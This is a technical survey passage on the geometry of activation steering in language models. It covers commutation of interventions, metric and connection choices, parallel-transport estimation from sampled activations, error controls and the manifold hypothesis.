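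On a globe, whether the order of two moves matters depends on how the moves are defined. Suppose a traveller starts on the equator at longitude 0° and covers 30° of arc to the east and 60° of arc to the north. Going east first leads to longitude 30°, while going north first leads to longitude 60°, because the meridians are closer together at latitude 60°. If the traveller instead increases the longitude by 30° and the latitude by 60°, both orders lead to the same place.

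| Space | Interventions | Does the order matter? | Can a loop turn a transported vector? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | Two fixed vectors | No | No |
| Plane | A shift and a rotation | Yes | No |
| Globe | Fixed changes in latitude and longitude | No | Yes |
| Globe | Fixed distances north and east | Yes | Yes |

The formula for the curvature tensor keeps the two effects apart:

R(X, Y)Z = ∇ₓ∇ᵧZ − ∇ᵧ∇ₓZ − ∇₍ₓ,ᵧ₎Z

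The subscripts x and y stand for the fields X and Y, and the subscript in the last term stands for their bracket [X, Y]. That term removes the contribution of the gap that appears when the flows of X and Y don't commute.

Alternating two interventions can also produce a change that neither makes alone. *Integrable Systems* (2026) illustrates this with a car whose driver can turn the front wheels and drive. Turning the wheels, driving, turning them back and reversing leaves the car facing a different way. Combining that rotation with more driving moves the car sideways, which is how drivers get into tight parking spaces.

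Ahnouch and Elaachak worked out the order effect for interventions that set a feature to a chosen value. To bring the reading along r₁ to the value a, one adds a multiple of the writer w₁:

T₁(h) = h + (a − r₁·h) w₁, with r₁·w₁ = 1

Let T₂ do the same for a second feature with the target b, and write δ₁ = a − r₁·h and δ₂ = b − r₂·h for the required changes. Then

T₁(T₂(h)) − T₂(T₁(h)) = δ₁ (r₂·w₁) w₂ − δ₂ (r₁·w₂) w₁

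The two operations commute for all activations and targets only if neither writer affects the other feature's reading.

For example, let the readers equal the writers, with w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.6, 0.8). An operator starts from the origin and wants both readings to be 1. Setting the first feature and then the second gives (1.24, 0.32), and the opposite order gives (1, 0.8). In both cases, the feature set last has a reading of 1 and the other has a reading of 1.24. The result depends on the order even though the space is flat and every direction in it is constant.

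A single intervention is enough to predict this effect, because r₂·w₁ is the change in the second reading from moving the activation one unit along w₁ alone. An experiment that swaps the order of two interventions therefore needs a baseline from each one alone. Without these baselines, ordinary side effects could be mistaken for an interaction between the two interventions, or even for curvature.

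Ahnouch and Elaachak subtract the linear prediction from the observed order effect and study the remainder. They simulated eight systems whose interventions had extra side effects that varied with the activation. The remainder for pairs of interventions predicted the unexplained error for new combinations of three with a median rank correlation of 0.964, compared with 0.269 for the size of the linear side effects alone. The result is encouraging, but the researchers built the nonlinear side effects into the simulation, so it doesn't show how large such effects are in a language model.

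### Many vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that a model's behaviour cannot identify a unique steering vector. Let J(x) be the matrix of derivatives of the model's output scores with respect to the activation x. A small steering vector v changes the output by about J(x)v. If J(x)v₀ = 0 for some nonzero v₀, then adding any multiple of v₀ to v leaves the effect unchanged to first order, so infinitely many vectors have the same first-order effect as v.

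They tested the idea on five traits, such as formality and politeness, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. They added a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to each steering vector, then used automatic classifiers to compare the generated texts. The average difference was 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below the usual threshold of 0.2 for a negligible effect.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the effect of the added vector depends on its relative size. If the steering vector had length 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 would turn it by only 5.7°. In another test, the perpendicular vector was as long as the steering vector and changed the output scores substantially. For formality in Qwen, steering moved the scores by 43.7, and the perpendicular vector moved them by a further 40.9. The scores are therefore sensitive to many perpendicular directions,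 even if the classifiers don't detect the difference.

The cosines between each difference in means and the direction of greatest variation in the same activations ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the classifier scores differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. This could mean that very different vectors have the same effect, or that neither vector changed the scores much.

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, found a much closer link between direction and effect. They replayed 960 interventions in Qwen3 14B and compared the original steering vector with others built by the same method but with randomised signs. Among the randomised vectors, the effect correlated at 0.94 with the cosine to the original vector, and every one that exceeded the original's average effect had a cosine above 0.80. Steering vectors may not be unique, but in this experiment the effect depended strongly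 on direction.

Even a little freedom in the choice of steering vector causes a problem for parallel transport. Suppose v and v + v₀ have the same effect at x, and P carries vectors from x to y. The transported vectors, Pv and Pv + Pv₀, have the same first-order effect at y only if J(y)Pv₀ = 0. Transport would therefore have to carry directions with no first-order effect at x to directions with no first-order effect at y. A connection based only on the shape of the activation manifold need not do this.

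For example, suppose the output depends only on the first coordinate near x and only on the second near y. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 5) have the same effect at x. In flat space, transport leaves both unchanged, but at y, (1, 0) has no effect and (1, 5) has an effect of 5. Testing behaviour at x therefore cannot show which vector to carry.

One solution is to choose a single vector at x by some other rule, such as requiring it to be tangent to the manifold. But on a curve, the tangent vectors at a point all lie along one line, and few behaviours will correspond to a direction along that line. The other solution is to use a pullback metric, which measures a vector's length by its effect on the output. Directions that don't affect the output then have length zero, so the metric matrix lacks the inverse needed in the formula for the Levi-Civita connection.

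## Which metric and which connection to use

Unlike the globe, activation space has no agreed metric, and carrying a steering direction along the same path can give different results under different metrics. Choosing a metric still leaves a choice of connection, because any space allows many. Ordinary steering at a model's last layer, for example, follows a connection other than Levi-Civita.

### Four ways to measure a step

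In the table, h is an activation, I is the identity matrix and J is a matrix of first derivatives.

| Metric | Matrix | J is the derivative of | Two small steps are equally long if they |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, restricted to the manifold | JᵀJ | the map from positions on the manifold to activations | cover the same distance in activation space |
| Density-scaled | I / (αe^(−E(h)) + β) | (none) | cover the same distance, after stretching regions where activations are rare |
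| Output pullback | JᵀgJ + εI | the later layers, from activation to output | change the output equally |
| Learned latent | JᵀJ + εI | a trained encoder, from activation to code | change the code equally |

The restricted Euclidean metric gives the projected derivative, under which a vector counts as unchanged if it turns only as much as it must to stay tangent to the manifold.

Wurgaft and colleagues define the density-scaled metric with an energy E(h), which is low where the model's activations are common. The positive constants α and β set how much longer a step is in an empty region than in a crowded one. At any single point, the metric scales lengths equally in all directions. If the density is the same across the manifold, the metric multiplies every length along it by the same factor, so transport along the manifold is the same as under the Euclidean metric.

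Where the density varies, this metric can make a flat space curved. Suppose activations in a flat plane follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in every direction, and β is negligible. The metric is then proportional to e^(r²/2σ²), where r is the distance from the centre, and its total curvature inside a circle of radius r is −πr²/σ². Carrying a vector around a circle of radius σ therefore reverses it. If β instead equals αe^(−E) on that circle, the vector turns by only 90°, and under the Euclidean metric it doesn't turn at all. Holonomy measured under this metric therefore depends partly on the choice of α and β.

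In the output pullback, g is a metric on the model's outputs. Wurgaft and colleagues found that paths based on outputs roughly followed the curves they had fitted to activations. But their comparison used one-dimensional curves, where tangent vectors cannot rotate relative to the curve, so it does not show that the two metrics would give the same transport.

*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) approximates the output pullback with a learned metric, because computing derivatives through the later layers takes a lot of computation. The metric comes from a Geometry-Aware Generative Autoencoder (GAGA), whose encoder compresses each activation into a code. The encoder is trained so that the straight-line distance between two codes should match the Hellinger distance between the corresponding outputs. The method needs a list of relevant tokens, such as the seven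 weekdays, but doesn't require labeling each prompt or deciding in advance whether the concept forms a loop. On the four tasks from Wurgaft and colleagues, its paths stayed closer to natural outputs than the alternatives for weekdays (by a factor of 12) and months (by a factor of 2.4), but did worse for letters and ages.

A learned metric of this kind is poorly suited to detecting holonomy. The code space is flat, so if the encoder maps a k-dimensional manifold one-to-one into a k-dimensional code space, JᵀJ is also flat. Transporting a vector around a loop that can shrink to a point then leaves it unchanged, whatever the language model does. Curvature can enter only through the εI term, or if the code has more dimensions than the manifold.

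### The pullback metric in real models

To produce its output, a transformer compares its final activation with one vector for each token in its vocabulary. Each dot product is a score called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), measures how far an output q has moved from the original output p. For a small step δ at an earlier layer,

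KL ≈ ½ δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀHJ

where J is the derivative of the final activation with respect to the earlier one, and H is the covariance of the token vectors under the model's predicted probabilities. H is the Fisher metric, the standard metric on probability distributions, written in terms of the final activation.

*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) computed G exactly for GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 dimensions. The table gives medians over 100 contexts per layer. The effective rank is a soft count of the directions that matter to the output. The last column is the smallest value of ‖G − cI‖ / ‖G‖ over all numbers c, using the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

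| Layer | Effective rank | Share of 768 dimensions | Difference from the nearest multiple of the identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18.2 | 2.4% | 99.6% |
| 6 | 28.6 | 3.7% | 99.4% |
| 9 | 116.5 | 15.2% | 97.8% |
| 11 | 131.0 | 17.1% | 98.0% |

In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the median effective rank was between 3 and 6 at every tested layer, out of 4,096 dimensions. These figures come from an approximation that kept only 50 directions.

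A difference of over 97% shows that the output responds to a few directions much more than to the rest. It isn't evidence of curvature, because curvature and transport both depend on how G changes between points. If G were the same lopsided matrix at every point, all its Christoffel symbols would be zero, and transport would keep a vector's coordinates fixed, as ordinary steering does.

G seems to change a good deal. At layer 9, its effective rank ranged from 39 to 152 across the middle half of the contexts. However, the contexts differ in more than the activation. Later attention modules also use the vectors at other token positions, so two prompts with identical activations at one position can have different matrices G. Strictly speaking, the output pullback defines a metric on activation space only for a fixed prompt. One solution is to average G over a set of reference prompts, as Picozzi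 (2026) does in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, but the choice of prompts then becomes part of the metric.

### Directions that the output ignores

The weekday task has eight possible outputs, the seven days and "other". Their probabilities add to 1, so at most seven independent directions at any activation can affect them. The other 4,089 directions in Llama 3.1 8B have length zero under the pure pullback. Adding εI gives every direction a positive length and makes the metric invertible, as the Levi-Civita formula requires. Oozeer and colleagues call this term "a structural part of the metric", not just a numerical convenience.

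The regularisation constant ε can determine the result of transport. Suppose the output responds to the coordinate x with strength 1 everywhere, and to y with a strength s that falls from 0.01 to 0.001 along x. Under the regularised metric, a unit step along y has length √(s² + ε). Levi-Civita transport preserves length, so the y-component of a vector pointing along y must grow as s falls.

| ε | Growth of a vector along y |
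|---|---|
| 0 | 10 times |
| 0.000001 | 7.1 times |
| 0.01 | 1.005 times |

Transport is practically the same as ordinary steering with the largest ε, but with the smallest it amplifies a component that hardly affects the output. The model's behaviour at the starting point does little to help choose between these ε values, since the output barely responds to y there.

This problem disappears on a manifold where every tangent direction clearly affects the output, because the metric restricted to that manifold is invertible without ε. The word grid from Wurgaft and colleagues may well be such a manifold, since both of its dimensions control the model's predictions. The problem probably remains on a 20-dimensional manifold in a model with an effective rank of about 5.

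### Three possible next tokens

The choice of connection is easiest to see in a model with only three possible next tokens. Its outputs are triples of probabilities that add up to 1, and they form a triangle whose corners are the outputs that give one token a probability of 1. If U and V are two small changes in the probabilities, the Fisher metric is

g(U, V) = U₁V₁/p₁ + U₂V₂/p₂ + U₃V₃/p₃

so the same change counts for more when the token is rare. Pistone (2019), in *Information Geometry of the Probability Simplex*, shows that replacing each probability p with 2√p turns this metric into the ordinary metric on a sphere of radius 2. Since the square roots are positive, the triangle becomes one eighth of the sphere.

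This is the same triangle with three right angles as in the globe example. Its area is 2π and its Gaussian curvature is 1/4, so Levi-Civita transport around its edge turns a vector by π/2, or 90°. The loop has to run just inside the edge, because some probabilities are zero on the edge and the metric breaks down there. If a model is never certain, its predictions cover less of the sphere. For a loop of geodesics whose corners are at probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, in the three possible orders, the turn is only 19.3°. The Hellinger distance gives the same connection, because it differs from this geometry only by a constant factor.

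Two other connections on the same triangle turn nothing. Under the exponential connection, a direction is unchanged if it makes the same change to the logits. Under the mixture connection, it is unchanged if it makes the same change to the probabilities. Pistone gives both transports from an output p to an output q as formulas. With U now standing for the relative change in each probability, they are

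exponential: U → U − Σ qᵢUᵢ

mixture: U → (p/q) U

Neither formula mentions a path, so both rules are flat and every route gives the same result.

But the two rules give different results. Suppose one step raises a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.73, and we want the corresponding step for a token that starts at 0.9.

| Connection | What stays the same | Result from 0.5 | Result from 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
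| Exponential | Change in log-odds (+1) | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| Levi-Civita | Length under the Fisher metric | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| Mixture | Change in probability (+0.23) | 0.73 | 1.13, which is impossible |

With three tokens, the two rules can give results that differ in direction as well as size. For example, one direction at equal probabilities raises token A at the expense of token B and leaves C unchanged. At probabilities of 80% for A and 10% each for B and C, the mixture rule still takes all of A's gain from B. The exponential rule raises A's logit and lowers B's by the same amount, so of every 24 units of probability that A gains, 17 come from B and 7 from C. The two resulting directions are 21.4° apart under the Fisher metric.

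According to *G-dual teleparallel connections in Information Geometry* (2022), each of the two rules results from declaring one full set of vector fields constant. Both are therefore flat by construction, like the navigator connection on the globe, so their path-independence is not evidence about a language model.

Averaging the Christoffel symbols of the two flat connections gives the Levi-Civita connection, which is curved. *An elementary introduction to information geometry* (2018) describes a whole family between and beyond them:

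Γ(α) = ½(1 + α) Γ(exponential) + ½(1 − α) Γ(mixture)

The Levi-Civita connection is the case α = 0. (This α is unrelated to the constant in the density metric.) On the triangle the curvature is (1 − α²)/4, so a researcher could obtain any curvature up to 1/4 by changing α and keeping the same metric.

A connection can also be built without a metric on activations. *A geometric relation of the error introduced by sampling* (Modenbach, 2026) builds one from the vectors and probabilities of the two most likely tokens. Its strength is proportional to 4p₁p₂, which peaks when the two tokens are equally likely and vanishes when the model is certain. It describes how a vector at a middle layer rotates as the final activation moves, so it does not directly match directions at two points of the same layer.

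### The connections behind two steering methods

Adding a fixed vector to the final activation changes the logits by the same amounts from any starting point. Ordinary steering at the last layer therefore matches directions at different points in the same way as the exponential connection. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary steering with "dual steering", an alternative based on the mixture connection.

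Park and colleagues' dual coordinates for an output are the average of the token vectors, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. A straight line in these coordinates gives different probabilities from a straight line between activations. Suppose one prompt gives "Paris" 79%, "Berlin" 1% and "the" 20%, and another swaps the figures for the two cities. Halfway between the activations, "the" rises to 53%, because this path favours tokens that are reasonably likely after both prompts. With only these three tokens, halfway between the dual coordinates corresponds to the plain average of the probabilities, which leaves "the" at 20%. The geodesic of the Fisher metric gives 29%. Park and colleagues liken the path between activations to AND and the path between dual coordinates to OR.

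Dual steering adds a linear probe's weights to the dual coordinates instead of the activation. They argue that this is the proper place for them, since a probe's weights are a covector. In terms of the final activation, a small dual step Δ satisfies

H Δ = εb

where b is the probe's weights, ε is now the size of the step, and H is the same covariance matrix as before. The direction of Δ changes from point to point because H does. Park and colleagues proved that, among all final activations with a given probe reading, dual steering finds the one whose output has the smallest KL divergence from the original, if such a minimum exists.

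Dual steps can also lead to impossible results, like the mixture connection's probability of 1.13. An average of token vectors can't leave the region those vectors enclose, so some dual steps have no corresponding activation. This often happens when the model is confident. If only "father" and "uncle" have more than negligible probability, H contains no variation from male to female words, and the equation has no solution for a gender probe. Park and colleagues therefore add a multiple of the identity to H, but this brings back the problem with ignored directions.

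They tested both methods on changes such as verb form and English to French in Gemma-3-4B, and on similar changes in a model that matches images to text. Both methods produced the target concept, but dual steering disturbed unrelated outputs less on all three measures. The gap sometimes narrowed when the steering vector was a difference in means between activations. That fits the distinction between displacements and covectors, since a probe's weights need converting before they are added to an activation and a difference in means does not. The better connection may therefore depend on the kind of steering direction being carried, even at one layer of one model.

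### Reasons to prefer one geometry

Oozeer and colleagues concede that activation space has no canonical metric, but they argue for the output pullback because activations matter only through the outputs they produce. On this view, two activations with the same output should be at distance zero. The argument is strong for weekdays, where the next token is the whole answer, but weaker for refusal or sycophancy, which span many tokens. Two activations can give the same next-token probabilities and still lead to different replies, because later positions attend to the vectors stored at earlier ones.

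Picozzi argues that behaviour can't single out the Euclidean metric, because we can change coordinates without changing behaviour, as Venkatesh and Kurapath also describe. On outputs, by contrast, Chentsov's theorem shows that the Fisher metric is the only one, up to scale, that is unaffected by changes that preserve statistical information. For example, splitting the token "cat" into "cat" and "Cat" in fixed proportions leaves all Fisher lengths the same.

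The argument is a strong objection to Euclidean transport on a curved manifold. Suppose activations lie on a sphere, and we stretch the polar axis to twice its length and adjust the later weights to compensate. Before the stretch, carrying a vector around latitude 60° turns it by 48.2°. Afterwards, the same loop turns it by 124.3°, although the model behaves exactly as before. The objection doesn't apply to ordinary steering with a fixed vector, because two vectors with the same coordinates before a linear map also have the same coordinates after it. The stretch changes lengths and angles, but carrying a fixed vector from one point to another doesn't depend on either.

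Invariance fixes the metric on outputs but allows the whole family of α-connections, including the two flat ones. The εI term added to the pullback metric is not invariant. Picozzi found that a steering step based on this metric stays the same under a change of coordinates if the added matrix is transformed too, but changes substantially if the matrix is reset to the identity. Wang and colleagues scale their version of ε to the size of G, so the result does not depend on the units, but stretching one coordinate more than another still changes it.

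Predictive success could break the tie, and the output pullback metric already has a good record. Picozzi used it to predict how much more a Euclidean step would disturb the output than a pullback step with the same effect. In 3,515 measurements on eleven models, the median ratio of measured to predicted values was 0.967. When Wang and colleagues replaced G with the identity in their method, the median disturbance to unrelated tokens was 1.3 times as large in GPT-2, 1.8 times in Llama-3-8B and 2.5 times in Qwen3-8B. They tested only three concepts, all verb endings, and the difference was not significant at the deepest layers they tested in the two larger models.

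These tests provide little evidence about the connection, because both methods recalculate the steering direction at every new activation and never carry one. Another of Picozzi's experiments did carry a vector. It used the pullback metric, averaged over four reference prompts, to find a single vector from four other prompts, then added that vector to eight new prompts to make four models prefer true statements or be less sycophantic. The average effect was in the intended direction in all 24 settings, and the vector disturbed the reference texts about 3 to 6 times less than a Euclidean vector did. Although the experiment used the pullback metric to find the vector, it carried the vector to new prompts as ordinary steering does, by leaving its coordinates unchanged. A curved connection would have to predict the right vector for those eight prompts better than this rule does.

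## Estimating transport from sampled activations

A metric and a connection define parallel transport on a known manifold. For a language model, researchers have only a finite set of activations, so they must estimate both the tangent spaces and the transport between them. The standard procedure needs only nearest neighbours and matrix algebra. It works well on densely sampled curves and surfaces, but its errors grow quickly with the dimension of the manifold and can be mistaken for curvature.

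### Fitting tangent spaces and aligning them

*Vector Diffusion Maps and the Connection Laplacian* (Singer and Wu, 2011) starts from n points on a k-dimensional manifold inside a d-dimensional space. Steps 1 to 3 come from that paper, and step 4 applies the result to a path.

1. For each point xᵢ, find its neighbours, meaning all other points within a distance r.
2. Subtract xᵢ from each neighbour, and give closer neighbours more weight. Find the k perpendicular directions in which these differences vary most. These local principal components form the columns of a d × k matrix Bᵢ, a basis for the estimated tangent space.
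3. For two nearby points xᵢ and xⱼ, compute the k × k matrix BⱼᵀBᵢ, factor it as UΣVᵀ (its singular value decomposition), and keep Qⱼᵢ = UVᵀ. This is the rotation or reflection closest to BⱼᵀBᵢ, so the step is a Procrustes alignment.
4. To carry a vector from x₁ through x₂ and x₃ to x₄, write it as coordinates a in the basis B₁. The transported vector is B₄Q₄₃Q₃₂Q₂₁a.

The arbitrary signs of principal components don't affect the estimated transport around a loop, as long as the loop starts and ends with the same basis. Replacing an intermediate basis B₂ by B₂W, where W is any rotation or reflection, changes Q₂₁ to WᵀQ₂₁ and Q₃₂ to Q₃₂W, so W cancels in the product Q₃₂Q₂₁.

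Singer and Wu replace the vector at each point with the average of its neighbours' vectors, after transporting each one to that point, rather than following single paths. With enough samples, the difference between a vector and this average gives the connection Laplacian, a second derivative of the vector field. This could test whether a steering field is constant with respect to the connection, but measuring holonomy still requires multiplying the transport maps around a loop.

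### Why alignment approximates parallel transport

The matrix BⱼᵀBᵢ projects vectors from one tangent space onto the next, which shrinks them as well as turning them. Alignment replaces this matrix with the closest rotation, which keeps the turn but discards the shrinkage. This avoids the error from repeated projection on the equator, where the north-east vector ended up too far north. With east and north as the basis at each point, the closest rotation is the identity, so the vector still points north-east.

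If the two points are a distance h apart, Singer and Wu proved that the error of one alignment, compared with parallel transport along the geodesic between them, is at most of order

r³ + h³

with high probability. They assume a smooth, compact manifold and independent samples that lie exactly on it, with a smooth density that is never zero. The radius r must also shrink in proportion to n^(−1/(k+2)) as the sample grows. Near a boundary, such as the two ends of the curves for letters and ages, the first term is r instead of r³.

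A path of length L takes L/h steps, so the h³ errors add up to at most a multiple of Lh², and the r³ errors to at most a multiple of Lr³/h. Shorter steps reduce the first bound but increase the second unless r shrinks too, so more steps are not always better, unlike in the ladder schemes, where the manifold is known.

The theorem concerns the Euclidean metric restricted to the manifold. Whitening the activations first, which gives them equal variance in every direction, changes the metric and can change the result, as stretching the sphere did. For a metric that varies from point to point, such as the output pullback, Procrustes alignment in activation space generally estimates the wrong connection.

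### How many samples a tangent space needs

With n samples and k intrinsic dimensions, the number of neighbours within a distance r of a point is roughly proportional to nrᵏ. If k is 10, halving r while keeping the same number of neighbours requires 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many samples.

Aamari and Levrard (2017), in *Non-Asymptotic Rates for Manifold, Tangent Space and Curvature Estimation*, proved that no method can avoid this kind of growth. For a manifold with s derivatives and samples without noise, the best possible worst-case error of the tangent spaces is of order

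(1/n)^((s−1)/k)

apart from a logarithmic factor. Local principal components achieve this rate for s = 2. For s = 3, one can do better by fitting a quadratic surface around each point instead of a flat one. The table shows how many times as many samples it takes to halve the error, ignoring the logarithm.

| Intrinsic dimensions | Local principal components (s = 2) | Quadratic fit (s = 3) |
|---|---|---|
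| 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 32 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,024 |

Curvature is harder to estimate than tangent spaces. The best possible error for a curvature estimate is of order (1/n)^((s−2)/k), so when s = 2, more data is not guaranteed to reduce it.

These are worst cases. Under Singer and Wu's stronger assumptions, the error in the local principal components is of order n^(−2/(k+2)), so halving it in ten dimensions takes 64 times as many samples. Even so, current datasets are of limited help. *From Directions to Regions* (2026), which describes activation space as a collection of locally flat regions, fits each of its models to 100 million activations from Gemma-2-2B or Llama-3.1-8B. On a ten-dimensional manifold, using that many activations instead of 100,000 would only halve the radius.

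The rates also require a lower bound on the manifold's reach. The reach is the largest distance within which every point of the surrounding space has a single nearest point on the manifold. A circle's reach is its radius, and two parallel sheets 0.1 apart have a reach of at most 0.05. Aamari and Levrard show that if the reach can be arbitrarily small, every method has a worst-case error of at least half the maximum possible error, however large the sample. This is because two sheets may pass so close together that it is impossible to tell from the data which one a point belongs to.

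### Errors in a single step

A large neighbourhood bends away from its tangent space. If all the neighbours of a point on a circle lie within 30° on one side, as they would at the end of an arc, the fitted line tilts by about 11° from the tangent, and halving the neighbourhood halves the tilt.

Bending can also replace a real direction with a false one. For example, suppose activations lie on a band of width 0.5 around a circle of radius 1, and a neighbourhood extends 60° each way from an activation in the middle of the band. Typical differences from this activation are 0.54 along the circle, 0.14 across the band and 0.23 towards the centre. The first two principal components therefore point along the circle and towards its centre, and the direction across the band is lost. Reducing the neighbourhood to 20° each way cuts the 0.23 to 0.03, so the second component points across the band.

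Noise has a larger effect in small neighbourhoods. Here, noise means any variation between prompts that doesn't belong to the manifold under study, since a language model computes its activations without randomness. If noise moves activations up to a distance σ off the manifold, Aamari and Levrard's bound on the tilt includes a term proportional to σ/r, where r is the neighbourhood radius. With σ = 0.05, this ratio is 0.1 radians (5.7°) for r = 0.5, but 0.5 radians (29°) for r = 0.1. Averaging over many neighbours can make the tilt smaller than the bound.

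The number of coordinates d does not appear in Aamari and Levrard's rates, but those rates assume that the total size of the noise is fixed. In activation spaces with thousands of dimensions, small noise in each coordinate adds up. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each of 4,096 coordinates has a typical length of 0.64. Singer and Wu warn that noise limits the method especially when the space has many dimensions and the noise affects all of them.

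The procedure also needs the right tangent-space dimension k. Singer and Wu count how many principal components it takes to explain a set share of the variance around each point, such as 90%, and use the median count over all points. On a surface where the standard deviation of activations is four times as large in one direction as in the other, the first component explains 16/17 of the variance, or 94%. The rule then returns a one-dimensional tangent space, in which a vector cannot rotate. Choosing k too large adds directions that contain only noise. The alignment still matches these directions between points, even though two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of only 0.016.

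Such false matches produce small singular values in Σ. These values are the cosines of the angles between the two tangent spaces, so they should be close to 1 for nearby points. Small values also make the alignment more sensitive to error. If k = 2, an error of 0.05 in one off-diagonal entry of BⱼᵀBᵢ and −0.05 in the other turns the alignment by 2.9° when both singular values are 1, and by 26.6° when both are 0.1.

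The choice of neighbours also affects the estimate. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026) found markedly higher holonomy in *Gauge-Invariant Representation Holonomy* when the two ends of a step shared no neighbours.

### Errors along a path

Suppose each step adds an error of 5° in the same plane. If the signs of the errors are random and independent, the errors partly cancel, and their typical total grows with the square root of the number of steps, reaching about 15° after nine steps. Noise is more likely to produce this pattern than errors that all have the same sign. Curvature can produce same-sign errors, because successive neighbourhoods may bend the same way, and the total after nine steps is then 45°.

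The error grows with the number of dimensions. In ten dimensions, a vector could rotate in 45 planes, and each coordinate direction lies in nine of them. With independent errors of 5° in every plane, a vector ends up about 43° from its correct direction after nine steps.

Small tilts in the estimated tangent spaces cause even smaller errors in transport. On a surface in ordinary space, aligning two tangent planes turns vectors in the same way as parallel transport between the planes' normals on a unit sphere. Stoytchev uses this map from planes to normals to explain curvature. On a flat sheet all the true normals are the same, so the error in radians equals the area on the sphere enclosed by the estimated normals and the true one. If one fitted plane tilts by 5.7° to the east and the next by 5.7° to the north, the alignment is off by 0.29°. The tilts would have to be about 24° to produce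 an error of 5°.

### A control with flat data

On flat data, transporting a vector around a loop that can shrink to a point should return it unchanged, but estimation errors will rotate it. Averaging the size of the rotation over many loops doesn't remove this error, because the size is never negative. Any estimate of holonomy therefore needs a control, obtained by running the same procedure on flat data with the same noise, density and sample size.

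One way to build the control is to project the activations onto a flat k-dimensional subspace, then add noise that matches the real activations' distances from their fitted tangent spaces. Projection can push distant parts of the manifold together, so the distances between neighbours need checking against the original data. The loops should have the same number and length of steps as those in the real data. Repeating the calculation with fresh noise shows how much rotation comes from error alone. The distances from the tangent spaces are partly due to bending as well as noise, so this control probably overstates the error slightly.

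If the root-mean-square rotation in a single plane is 25° for real loops and 15° for flat ones, and the errors are independent of the curvature, the estimated rotation from curvature is √(25² − 15²) = 20°, rather than the 10° given by subtracting the angles.

*A Gauge Theory of Superposition* (Javidnia, 2026) uses random bases as a control, which shows how much rotation to expect when neighbouring tangent spaces are unrelated. This test is much easier to pass than a comparison with flat data.

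Researchers can also change the loop's size to check whether the measured rotation comes from curvature or from estimation error. On a smooth surface, scaling a small loop to twice its width roughly quadruples the rotation from curvature, because it quadruples the enclosed area. If the steps stay the same length, the larger loop has twice as many of them, so the total from independent errors grows only by a factor of √2. Estimates of real holonomy from two separate halves of the data should also agree in direction and size. Running the loop backwards doesn't help separate curvature from error, because it only inverts every alignment.

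A negative result needs its own control, which applies the same procedure to a surface of known, nonzero curvature, sampled with the same noise and density as the activations. If the procedure can't detect rotation there, failing to detect it in a language model is little evidence that it is absent.

### Whether activations form a manifold

All of these methods assume there is a manifold to estimate. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested this assumption on token embeddings, the vectors a model assigns to tokens before its first layer.

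They counted how many tokens lie within a distance r of a given token. On a k-dimensional manifold this number grows like rᵏ, so on logarithmic axes the graph is a straight line with slope k, as long as r is smaller than the reach. A statistically significant change of slope is evidence against a manifold. They also tested the weaker hypothesis that the tokens lie on a fibre bundle, which can have more dimensions at small distances than at large ones. A cable, for example, looks three-dimensional close up and one-dimensional from far away. On a fibre bundle, the slope can fall as r grows, but it can't rise.

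| Model | Tokens | Tokens rejecting a manifold | Tokens rejecting a fibre bundle (small / large r) | Median dimension (small / large r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 / 7 | 389 / 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 / 1 | 4,096 / 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 / 2 | 48 / 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 / 0 | 108 / 5 |

The test rejects the manifold hypothesis at only about one token in 700 to 1,000, but it cannot confirm the hypothesis at the others. A rejection can mean a singular point, such as a sharp tip or a place where pieces of different dimension meet, or just strong curvature. Variation in dimension is the bigger problem for local principal components. In Mistral 7B, the middle half of the small-radius dimension estimates ranged from 9 to 220, so no single k would suit all tokens.

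Steering usually acts on middle layers, where activations also depend on context. Robinson and colleagues argue that context does not reliably remove singularities. They prove that, under certain conditions on the dimension and on the lengths of the prompt and response, singularities persist in the output of almost any transformer. All four models meet these conditions with the median dimensions for large r, but only Mistral and Pythia do with those for small r.

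The theorem does not locate the singular points among the activations for a particular task. Transport can still be defined along a path that avoids them but, as on the cone, the result can depend on which side of a singular point the path passes.

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, raise a more basic objection. A vocabulary is finite, so a model can receive only a countable number of prompts, and the resulting activations have dimension zero in the strict mathematical sense. That is correct, but a manifold can still be a good model of activations over a range of distances, even if it doesn't describe them at every scale. Similarly, the world's cities are a finite set of points, but it is still useful to say that they lie on a sphere.

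Their second argument matters more in practice. A common way to estimate dimension, TwoNN, uses the distances r₁ and r₂ from each activation to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours:

k ≈ n / Σ log(r₂/r₁)

The median ratio r₂/r₁ is 1.41 in two dimensions, 1.07 in ten and 1.04 in twenty, so small errors in the distances matter more as the dimension rises. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the estimated dimension rises from the first layer to a peak in the middle layers in all six models it examined. *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) found a similar rise, followed by a gradual decline near the output. This pattern appeared in models of several sizes and from early in training.

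Schulte and Rügamer point out that the true dimension cannot rise from layer to layer, because each layer can stretch distances by at most a fixed factor and such a map never increases dimension. They conclude that the estimates do not track the true dimension, and they show that common estimators give values far too low when the true dimension is high. The estimates closely follow how evenly the variance spreads over directions.

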